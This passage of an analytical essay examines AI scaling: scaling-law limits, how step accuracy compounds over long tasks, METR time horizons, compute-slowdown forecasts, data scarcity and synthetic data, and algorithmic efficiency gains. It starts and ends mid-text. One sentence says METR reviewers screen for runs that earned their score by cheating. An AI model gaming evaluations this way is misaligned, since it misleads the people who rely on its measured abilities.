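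Without efficiency gains, progress almost stops, because each year adds the same amount of compute to a growing total. The second row is close to what better chips alone would provide if compute per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.4 each year and a lab's budget stayed flat. The third row uses a 2020 estimate of how fast training methods for image recognition had improved.

Lu concludes that continued scaling requires repeated doublings of efficiency, but this conclusion depends on the model's fixed yearly budget. Bigger budgets have driven most of the recent growth in training compute, so scaling could have continued for a while with no gain in efficiency. Lu's model describes the period after budgets stop growing. It is also somewhat too optimistic about the first row, because it adds up compute over all the years as if it went into training one AI model, while labs usually start a new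 one from scratch. In Lu's model, a one-time gain in efficiency is not enough to sustain scaling. A thirtyfold gain would cut reducible loss by about 40 per cent, and cutting the remaining reducible loss by another 40 per cent would take another thirtyfold gain.

### Where the laws stop applying

Each scaling law describes one way of training. A better method shifts the whole curve, as CoCa did for image recognition, and a law fitted to the old method can't predict when this will happen. It is less clear whether a new method can also make the curve steeper. Hoffmann and colleagues urged researchers to aim for this, since their exponents were well below one half. But the exponents may depend mainly on the text. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicted how loss falls with more data from two properties of a text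 collection: how quickly the link between two tokens weakens with the distance between them, and how much a longer context helps to predict the next token. The predictions matched experiments with two types of transformer, without any constants adjusted to fit. The experiments used small models and two modest collections, so it is too early to say that engineers can't change the exponent.

The laws also rest on models far smaller than today's. DeepMind's runs at fixed compute budgets went up to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and Grok 4 used more than 100,000 times as much. Even in its own data, DeepMind saw the best achievable loss bend away from a straight line, so small and large models gave different forecasts. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the Chinchilla formula describes DeepMind's runs well when fitted to all of them. When it is fitted only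 to the runs that used less compute, its predictions for the others get worse as the gap in compute grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local descriptions whose slope can differ from one range to another.

These formulas all predict loss, but not which tasks a model will be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth fall in loss could hide large changes in ability, much as a country's growth figures don't show which inventions produced the growth.

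## What small gains in accuracy are worth in practice

A slightly lower error rate can greatly increase how much work a model finishes, which is what users care about. Most work takes many steps, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. Halving the reducible loss can therefore be worthwhile even though it takes a hundred times the compute.

### How reliability compounds

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its mistakes are independent of one another, and a single mistake ruins the task. It then finishes a task of n steps with probability p^n. To find the longest task H that it finishes with probability s, set p^H equal to s, which gives

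H = ln s ÷ ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps it finishes half the time | Steps it finishes 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When mistakes are rare, the number of steps a model can complete with a 50 per cent chance of success is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task it can finish. Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds less than one point to a test score but lets the model finish tasks about ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that tests of short tasks make progress look slower than it is.

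The formula doesn't show whether these gains justify the compute, though. If errors per step fell in proportion to the reducible loss, a hundredfold increase in compute would halve them and so only double the length of the tasks a model could complete, which is still a small gain for so much compute. Compounding makes the extra compute worthwhile only if errors on real tasks fall faster than the loss does, and only measurement can show whether they do.

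### Experiments with a very simple long task

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that is hard only because it is long. They gave each model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn, they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

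All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time, yet larger models lasted for many more turns than small ones. Even the best one, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Sinha and colleagues saw no sign of diminishing returns to size, but they tested at most four sizes per family, too few to fit a scaling law.

The results also contradict the assumption that mistakes are independent. A model with a constant accuracy of 95.5 per cent would fail half of its runs by turn 15. Qwen3-32B started close to 100 per cent, so its accuracy must have dropped. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of a model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the model made. The researchers' explanation is that training teaches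 a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a list of errors is another error. Models with more than 200 billion parameters had the same weakness. Versions of Qwen3 trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have it, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

Another test measured how many numbers the models could add up in a single turn with at least 80 per cent success. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, answering without reasoning first, could add no more than six. Among models that reasoned first, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the formula, Gemini's result corresponds to an accuracy of 99.81 per cent per step and GPT-5's to 99.99 per cent. On a single-step test, the two would differ by less than 0.2 percentage points, but GPT-5 could handle a task 18 times as long.

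Real work is harder than this because the model also has to decide what to do, but it is easier in that a mistake need not be fatal. A model that runs its own code can find many of its errors. If it repairs nine mistakes out of ten, its error rate falls from 1 per cent per step to 0.1 per cent, and the number of steps it has an even chance of completing rises from 69 to about 690, even though its first attempts are no better. Checking takes extra compute and works only for mistakes the model can detect, such as those that make a test fail. A misunderstanding of what the customer wanted may go unnoticed until the end.

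### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizons, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measure the length of real tasks without counting steps. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable timings, it estimates the time. Each AI model gets a set of tools and six attempts at every task, and reviewers look for runs that earned their score by cheating.

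METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that links a model's chance of success to the human time t:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50 per cent time horizon and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a horizon of two hours and b equal to 1, the curve gives an 80 per cent chance on half-hour tasks and 20 per cent on eight-hour tasks. The hours measure a task's difficulty, not how long the model works on it. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

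GPT-5's results show that real failures are far from independent slips. Its horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in all six attempts on about a third, failed all six on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had run a constant risk of error per minute of work, it would have succeeded in all six attempts on fewer than 7 per cent of these tasks. So GPT-5 probably lacked some skill that the failed tasks required, and longer horizons come from new skills as well as fewer slips.

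### The latest values and their weaknesses

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, gave OpenAI's o1 a horizon of 39 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours in late 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 about twelve in February 2026. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the twelve-hour estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 could do most of the 228 tasks, only 31 of which take people eight hours or more. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

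The growth rate of time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. In January 2026 METR estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days since 2019 and 131 days since 2023, which multiply the horizon by 3.6 and 6.9 a year. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon but doesn't change the growth rate. The growth rate would be wrong if the error were larger for long tasks than for short ones, for instance if METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

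A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people also doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Progress would seem to accelerate as models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range, even if they were improving at a constant pace.

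A more serious problem is that the horizons may not carry over to ordinary work. The tasks come with clear instructions, and the scale is based on how long they take people who know no more about a project than a new employee would. In March 2026 METR reported that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark.

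METR's newest evaluation, from November 2026, includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgment (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Some abilities kept growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

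In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with data on how employees of OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. The extrapolation converts a general index of AI ability into METR's hours, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. If both horizons doubled every 131 days, a 33-fold gap would put real work a little under two years behind. Naam finds that between June and October OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated ones, which would make the lag longer.

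### What a compute slowdown would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect time horizons to compute. They assume that a model's horizon depends on its effective compute, and that researchers find better methods by running experiments, which take compute too. If new ideas get harder to find, keeping methods improving at a steady rate takes exponentially more experiments. Growth in compute then helps twice, through larger training runs and through better methods:

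growth of time horizon = a × (1 + r) × growth of compute

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the horizon rises by 0.454 per cent when effective compute rises by 1 per cent. They also cite an estimate that methods at OpenAI eventually improve by 0.95 per cent when experiments get 1 per cent more compute. With these values, the horizon grows with roughly the 0.89th power of compute. If the logarithmic growth rate of compute halves, the horizon takes twice as long to double.

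They estimated a from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which models of different sizes share training methods. They mostly inferred the horizons from other benchmarks. A single slope fitted both families well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, though the line flattened somewhat at the top of that range.

The value of a, 0.454, is the most direct answer to the objection about returns. With methods unchanged, a hundredfold increase in compute makes the horizon about eight times as long (100^0.454) but only halves the reducible loss. Errors on real tasks seem to fall faster than the loss. However, two families are weak evidence for the exact value of a. Returns also still diminish, because doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times the compute.

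Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's 2025 projections, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. Models would then complete month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, this milestone would come seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the wait falls in the slow period. For example, if the doubling time for task length goes from 7 months to 14 at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the end of that year comes one year late, and one due at the end of 2030 comes three years late. If returns also flatten, as they may be doing in the two families, week-long tasks would arrive seven years late instead of two.

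The historical record isn't enough to confirm that compute drives the horizon. Both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so the ratio between their growth rates would have been constant whether or not one caused the other. OpenAI's staff also grew steadily, by a factor of about 1.6 a year. When Whitfill and colleagues added researchers to the model, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of the horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50. A bigger limitation is that the model excludes by assumption the case where AI takes over the research and improves methods without more compute.

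Their date for when models will complete month-long tasks already looks too late. A working month is about 166 hours, less than four doublings from Opus 4.6's time horizon of twelve hours. Models would reach it in early 2028 at the slower of METR's two rates, and in mid-2027 at the faster one. Even starting from 5.3 hours, the bottom of the confidence interval, they would reach it in late 2028 at the slower rate. A compute slowdown wouldn't delay milestones that models reach before it begins, so it would mainly affect tasks that take people many months or years.

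### Forecasts and results

Other forecasts have also been too low. In January 2026 Cotra expected the longest horizon to be about 24 hours at the end of the year, but by early March she was calling the software forecasts "much too conservative".

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many predictions with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer but also expected slower progress than occurred. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected what they promised within six months to take six to eighteen months would have predicted well.

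Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In March 2025, Todd projected what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued, and progress was faster than that. But Todd correctly predicted that larger training runs, reinforcement learning, longer thinking and better software around the models would all keep working.

However, forecasters don't always fall short. Epoch AI looked at a survey of predictions for 2025 and found that the median forecast was close to the result on most benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, the median forecast was 40 per cent and the best model scored 40.7 per cent.

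### Returns when inputs also grow

Forecasts like these are about progress per year, while the objection is about progress per unit of resources. Todd's results can't settle the objection, because labs increased their resources very quickly over the same 18 months. FrontierMath is a particularly poor guide to the returns on those resources, because if many of its problems are about equally hard, the score jumps once models reach that level, regardless of how much compute the last improvement took.

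As a rough comparison, time horizons have grown by a factor of 3.6 a year since 2019, and the cost of training a leading model has grown by a factor of about 3.5. Each doubling of the training cost has therefore come with models that can complete tasks about twice as long. That is far better than the loss curves suggest, but it includes the contribution of better methods, and the training cost leaves out most experiments and salaries. Since 2023 horizons have grown faster than training costs, but labs have also put more compute into reinforcement learning and longer answers, so the faster growth is only weak evidence that a given amount of compute now achieves more.

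The value of an AI that can do longer tasks, or do them more reliably, depends on how much work people still have to do. Suppose a person takes eight hours to do a job, at a cost of $800. An AI attempt costs $50, checking it takes an hour and costs $100, and the person redoes the whole job if the AI failed. The average cost is $550 at 50 per cent reliability, $310 at 80 per cent and $158 at 99 per cent. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent saves only another $7, but if the firm then trusts the model enough to skip the check, it saves $100 more. If checking takes four hours instead of one, using the AI at 50 per cent reliability costs an average of $850, which is more than doing the job without it.

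## Whether training data will run short

A hundredfold increase in compute calls for about ten times as much text, because model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate.

### How much text there is

The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its V4 models on a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). A successor with a hundred times the compute would need about 320 trillion. Under the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the best amount for Grok 4 would have been about 41 trillion tokens if all its compute had gone into one pass over text, or 410 trillion with a hundred times the compute.

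In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated how much text people have put online, and they revised the figures in 2024. Their estimate for the indexed web started from about 250 billion pages in Google's index, each with about 7,000 bytes of plain text. A token takes about four bytes.

| Source | Trillions of tokens |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages | 130 |
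| Indexed web | 510 (130 to 2,100) |
| Whole web, including closed platforms and private messages | 3,100 |
| Images, converted to tokens | 300 |
| Video, converted to tokens | 1,350 |

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revised paper, estimates the stock of training text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The estimate includes two adjustments. It counts only 10 to 40 per cent of web text as good enough to train on, a judgement based on filtering experiments. It also multiplies the stock by up to five, because a lab can use the same text several times.

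Villalobos and colleagues expected a single training run to use up the public text in about 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. That run would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the estimate for Grok 4. Money, chips and electricity should allow a run of 100 to 1,000 times Grok 4's by around 2030, so text would run short near the low end of that range. The shortage would come about a year earlier if labs trained smaller models on more text, as many do to make the models cheaper to run.

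In practice, labs may find much less text than estimated. The K2 Team, a university group that publishes its training data and models, combined Common Crawl with two other web crawls and curated sources. After cleaning the text and removing duplicates, the team had 6.75 trillion tokens, not counting separate collections in other languages (*K2-Horizon*, 2026). That is about 5 per cent of the estimate for Common Crawl alone.

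The stock of training text grows by at most 10 per cent a year and is hard to enlarge on purpose. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Private messages and closed platforms hold far more, but using them would violate people's privacy, and different companies control them. Even using all of that text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

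### Getting more from the same text

The simplest remedy is to train on the same text again. In 2023, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that up to about four passes were nearly as good as fresh text. Under the paper's fitted formula, later passes add less and less, so the value of a collection approaches a limit, which Villalobos and colleagues put at 3 to 15 times its size in fresh text. Mixing in computer code further doubled the supply.

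Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes over the same text, then estimated how much fresh text would give the same loss in a single pass. Each token in a second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. At the usual ratio of text to model size, the average value of a repeated token fell to half that of a fresh one after four or five passes. At that value, five passes over a collection are worth one pass over fresh text three times its size (1 + 4 × 0.5).

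More passes can also raise the loss, which the 2023 formula doesn't allow for. Chai and Xiong could compare some of their repeated runs with a single pass over the same text, and about a quarter of those ended with a higher loss. For a collection of 500 million tokens, their fit gives the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes, and compute beyond that makes the model worse. Such a run takes about 40 times the compute of a single pass with a model sized for that much text. If the same ratio held for 100 trillion tokens, a run could reach about 200 times Grok 4's compute before more compute stopped helping, but that is a very long extrapolation from such small models.

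Repetition fails because the model starts to memorise the text instead of learning patterns that hold elsewhere. One defence is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, so that a parameter stays large only if the text keeps reinforcing it. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested this defence for a lab with only 200 million tokens but no limit on compute. With ordinary settings, the best loss was 3.75, and beyond a certain size, larger models did worse. With up to 30 times the usual weight decay, loss kept falling as model size increased, towards a limit of 3.43.

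They did better still with ensembles, which average the next-token scores of several separately trained models. One explanation is that each model picks up different features of the text. The estimated limit for an ensemble of many large models was 3.17, and the ordinary method would have needed 5.17 times as much text to reach it. The 5.17 figure rests on several extrapolations. Without them, the best ensemble, of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the ordinary method would with 3.75 times as much text.

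Training the ensemble's five models for 16 passes each would use roughly ten thousand times the compute of a balanced single pass over 200 million tokens, so a lab with only a hundredfold increase in compute couldn't use the same method. Running an ensemble also takes a lot of compute, but Kim and colleagues reduced this by training one small model on text written by an ensemble of eight. The small model kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement.

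The fitted curves suggest that the saving is about the same factor for any amount of text, so it would be a one-time gain. The largest collection tested had 1.6 billion tokens, one twenty-thousandth as many as DeepSeek's.

In a more practical experiment, the researchers continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, while ordinary training on the full 73 billion tokens reached 39.2 per cent. This comparison overstates the benefit of ensembles, because about half of the improvement over ordinary training on the 4 billion tokens came from smaller batches and repeating the data, neither of which was used in the run on 73 billion.

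In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) combined strong weight decay with additional training on passages with random words hidden. Adding the hidden-word training helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. They also found that strong weight decay accounts for most of a larger gain reported for diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a passage. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) presents these models as better at learning from limited text than models that predict the next word. With the usual weight decay, Xu and colleagues also found a diffusion model ahead, with a loss of 3.60 against 3.88. With strong weight decay, the two models' losses were much closer, at 3.48 and 3.42.

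### Filtering, images and video

Filtering improves the average quality of the text but leaves less of it. The K2 Team had three programs rate every web document and used the highest of the three ratings. Even so, only 28 per cent of the tokens were in the top two of five quality tiers. Labs can combine filtering with repetition. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on 10 trillion tokens and then on another trillion selected from the same corpus with a much stricter filter. Villalobos and colleagues expected little from better selection. In one experiment they cite, it helped about as much as adding 20 per cent more data.

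Images and video would add 1,650 trillion tokens to the 510 trillion on the indexed web, roughly quadrupling the supply. There is little reason to expect a model to learn as much from each of these tokens as from a token of text, since much of a video consists of nearly identical frames. If it did, the larger supply would support about 18 times as much compute.

But images do seem to help with text. Moonshot, another Chinese lab, trained its Kimi K2 model on 15.5 trillion tokens (*Kimi K2*, 2025). For the next version, Kimi K2.5, it added about 15 trillion more tokens of text and other media, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. According to *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), training on text and images together improved the model's abilities with both.

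### Text written by models

Developers of open models already get much of their text from other models. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) and *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) both give figures, as does *K2-Horizon*:

| Model | Training tokens | Written by models |
|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon (four of its six models) | 22 trillion | About 10 trillion |
| Trinity Large | 20 trillion | Over 8 trillion |
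| Solar Open | 19.7 trillion | 4.5 trillion |

The main worry about training models on text written by other models is that quality declines. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which each model was trained on the output of the one before. The text became more uniform and less realistic, because each model lost some of the variety in human writing. Mixing in human text reduces the problem. Kim and colleagues had a model with 300 million parameters write text, then trained a new model of the same size on that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model reached a lower loss than the first.

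Most generated text in these corpora is rewritten from existing text. For Trinity Large, about 6.5 trillion of the 8 trillion generated tokens are rewritten web pages. *From Data to Device* (2026) tested rewriting on 84 billion tokens of German text that a filter had rated poorly. A model with 8 billion parameters rewrote the pages as textbooks, children's textbooks or blog posts. A smaller model trained only on the rewritten text did as well as models trained on text that was originally better. Rewriting can therefore make some of the text that filters discard useful for training.

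Part of the improvement may come from knowledge already in the rewriting model. That would fit a result in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), where a one-billion-parameter model was too weak to produce useful rewrites. A lab with too little text to train a capable model can't make up for the shortage by rewriting that text unless it uses a better model from elsewhere.

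Variety is the hard part of having models write new training material. The K2 Team asked a model for programming exercises, and 73 per cent of them ended with "Good luck!" To vary the exercises, the team based each on one of 1,304 programming concepts, a random piece of real code and a set of choices such as difficulty and subject. The concepts and choices alone allow 66 billion combinations. Repetitive text compresses more, so the team tested the new exercises by compressing them and found that they compressed about as much as natural text and code.

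The team didn't check most of the answers. It argues that a wrong solution contains thousands of tokens of sound steps, and that discarding it would make the data less varied. It credits its largest gains to new and varied data, most of which was generated.

However, another of its findings suggests that generated text can't fully replace human text. The mixture of data that worked best for models with 1.5 billion parameters was forecast to be the worst of three for a model with 32 billion. Material such as worked mathematics helped small models quickly and then stopped helping, while web text became more valuable as models grew. The forecast difference was only about two points on the average test score, but labs short of text would be training models with far more than 32 billion parameters.

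The supply of generated text grows with compute, unlike the gains from repetition, ensembles or video. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. If a model the same size as the new one writes half of the training text, generating that text adds only a sixth to the FLOP used for training. It adds more than a sixth to the chip time, because chips run less efficiently when they generate text.

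People also review some of this text. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) reports that developers and coding agents made 7.38 billion commits (saved sets of changes) on the code-hosting site GitHub in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. People tested and selected some of that code, and the selected code goes into training data.

### From text to tasks

Reinforcement learning, in which models learn by attempting tasks, depends less on how much text exists than on how many good tasks a lab can make. Each task needs an instruction, a working environment such as a copy of a website or a software project, and a program that checks the result.

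The model must also solve each task sometimes but not always, because it learns nothing from a task it always solves and gets no successful attempts from one it never solves. Tasks, unlike text, therefore stop being useful once models improve enough to always solve them, and someone has to make harder ones.

People still do much of this work. Developers have paid about $20,000 for each copy of a commercial website, and OpenAI has bought hundreds, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. If one copy is used for a thousand tasks, it costs $20 a task. In an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain cite a report that in 2025 Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year.

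Models can make tasks for much less. *CUA-Gym* (2026) describes 32,112 computer-use tasks with automatic checks, which a model produced for about $0.11 each. *CrossEnv* (2026) reports getting 51,566 candidate tasks from 100 combined environments, using an average of about 4,000 tokens per task to build the environments. That figure excludes writing out the tasks and rejecting bad ones.

Rejected tasks account for a large part of the cost of generating new ones. In *AutoDataBench*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave five leading AI agents an existing task and a record of a particular model's attempts at it. Each agent had 45 minutes to write a new task that would exercise the same weaknesses. A new task was usable only if the model solved it in one to four of six attempts and it wasn't a disguised copy of the original. Between 75 and 85 per cent of the new tasks were too easy or too hard.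 The agent that got the difficulty right most often did so largely by staying close to the original tasks, and a judge rejected 7 of its 12 tasks of suitable difficulty.

No agent scored above 20 out of 100, and each usable task cost between $4.81 and $27.69. When the strongest agent had four times as long, it scored much higher at almost the same cost per usable task, so over that range the number of usable tasks grew roughly in proportion to spending on compute.

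Even $28 is little compared with the cost of training on a task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens, or $480 per task. Using the task five times would cost $2,400. Mechanize sells tasks, so it has an interest in concluding that labs should pay for good ones. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, puts the cost at $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task, but a reader replied that this was at least ten times too low.

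Training once on each of a million tasks, at $480 per task, would cost about as much as the computing for a leading training run. Where a program can check the answers, compute will probably limit this kind of training before the price of tasks does. Other fields depend on people. Luo and colleagues point out that an expert still has to define a correct result, and that each new field needs its own experts. Their task-writing agents also transferred poorly between fields. The one that wrote the best tasks for command-line work scored zero on office workflows.

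## How much better training algorithms have saved

Researchers measure the compute-equivalent gain from better training methods by choosing a result, such as a certain accuracy on a set of photographs, and comparing the compute that methods from different years need to reach it.

Counting FLOP separates the effect of better methods from the effect of better hardware, while measuring money or time combines them. In DAWNBench, a contest that Stanford University started in 2017, entrants tried to train an image classifier to a set accuracy as quickly or cheaply as possible. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports that the lowest cost fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, a factor of 184. The FLOP needed for the same accuracy had fallen only tenfold in about four years, so much of the drop in cost came from cheaper and better-used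 hardware. The choice of target accuracy also matters, because Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning* warns that an entrant can tune a network to reach a low accuracy quickly in ways that keep it from reaching a higher one.

### The first estimates

Hernandez and Brown, who worked at OpenAI, retrained a series of published image classifiers and stopped each one as soon as it matched AlexNet. They multiplied the FLOP per image by the number of images and by the number of passes through the data:

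| Network | Reduction in passes | Reduction in compute per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet (2017) | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet (2019) | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet needed 2.6 times as much compute per pass as AlexNet, but it learned so much faster that it needed less compute overall. Training efficiency improved 44-fold in total over seven years, doubling every 16 months, or growing 1.7-fold a year. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period.

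Small choices in training change the measured saving a good deal. Shrinking the training steps smoothly instead of in sudden drops often raised it by a factor of two to four, with no meaningful change in the networks' final accuracy. AlexNet had reached 99.6 per cent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its training had stopped there, the measured saving would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

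Hernandez and Brown still think the 44-fold figure is too low, because savings can be measured only after some system has first reached the result. AlexNet was itself a large advance, and nobody knows how much compute earlier systems would have needed to match it.

For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used statistics instead of retraining old networks. They collected 231 models whose loss on Wikipedia articles or newspaper text was known, and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which every parameter and every token becomes more useful each year:

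L = A ÷ (N × e^(at))^α + B ÷ (D × e^(bt))^β

Here t is time in years, and a and b are the yearly rates at which methods make parameters and text more effective. Compute is proportional to N times D, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At a halving time of about eight months, the compute needed would fall by a factor of around 22,000 over the nine years from 2014 to 2023. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period.

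Nobody has observed a saving of 22,000 times, and no comparison in the data shows even 10,000, partly because nobody in 2014 trained a language model with enough compute to compare. The fit also doesn't show whether parameters or text became more effective, since many combinations of a and b match the data about equally well and only their sum is stable.

A more damaging criticism is that the fit assumes every lab's methods were equally good at any given time. If the labs with the most compute also had the best methods, the fit would attribute some of the methods' contribution to compute. If instead researchers published small models mainly when the method was unusually good, the fit would understate the contribution of compute and overstate that of methods. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 work, accepts in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that correcting for this could make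 the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower.

### Removing one innovation at a time

To find out which changes produced the saving, Gundlach and colleagues took them out again. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they start with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replace one component at a time with an older version and measure how much more compute the network then needs to reach a fixed loss:

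| Modern component | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 times |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter | 1.67 times |
| Rotary encoding, a way of marking the order of words | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU, a newer formula for a unit's output | 1.17 times |
| Newer schedules for shrinking the training steps | Under 1.05 times |

Multiplying the separate savings overstates their combined effect. For the full change from the older kind of network to the modern transformer, the product is a factor of 21.7, but the measured saving was a factor of 7.9. For four changes made since 2017, the product is 3.55 and the measured saving 1.33. Removing one part from a network whose other parts were chosen to suit it does more damage than the part contributed. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern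 car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T. Anyone who combines the gains reported in separate papers will overestimate the total in the same way.

The figures of 7.9 and 1.33 come from lines fitted through many training runs. Comparing single runs gives 5.9 and 2.7, so the measurements are rough, but either way the total is far below 22,000. The total rises to about 76 when it includes published estimates for better data, better ways to split text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts networks, which use only a few of their many blocks for each token.

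### A gap that widens with compute

That leaves a factor of about 290 to explain. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the explanation in changes that save more compute in larger training runs. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. LSTMs are the recurrent networks that most language models used before the transformer. They fitted a power law to the reducible loss for each family. The exponent for compute was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs.

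Because the slopes differ, no single number describes the saving. Setting the two losses equal gives

saving ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

where C is the transformer's training compute. Every tenfold increase in C therefore multiplies the saving by about 2.4. Within the experiments, it rose from 7.9 times at a reducible loss of 3.4 to 29 times at a loss of 2.5. A transformer with the older components had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one, so the small improvements since 2017 save about the same share of compute at every size.

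The other change whose savings grow with scale is the better balance between model size and data. Gundlach and colleagues calculated these savings without running experiments on this change. They assumed the Chinchilla formula was correct and worked out how much compute a lab would waste by following the older advice of Kaplan and colleagues, who favoured larger models and less text. By this calculation, the newer balance saves almost nothing at 10^20 FLOP but cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. At Grok 4's scale it would cut compute by a factor of more than 200, although no lab would have followed the old advice that far without noticing the waste.

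They then extended everything to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Saving at 2023 compute |
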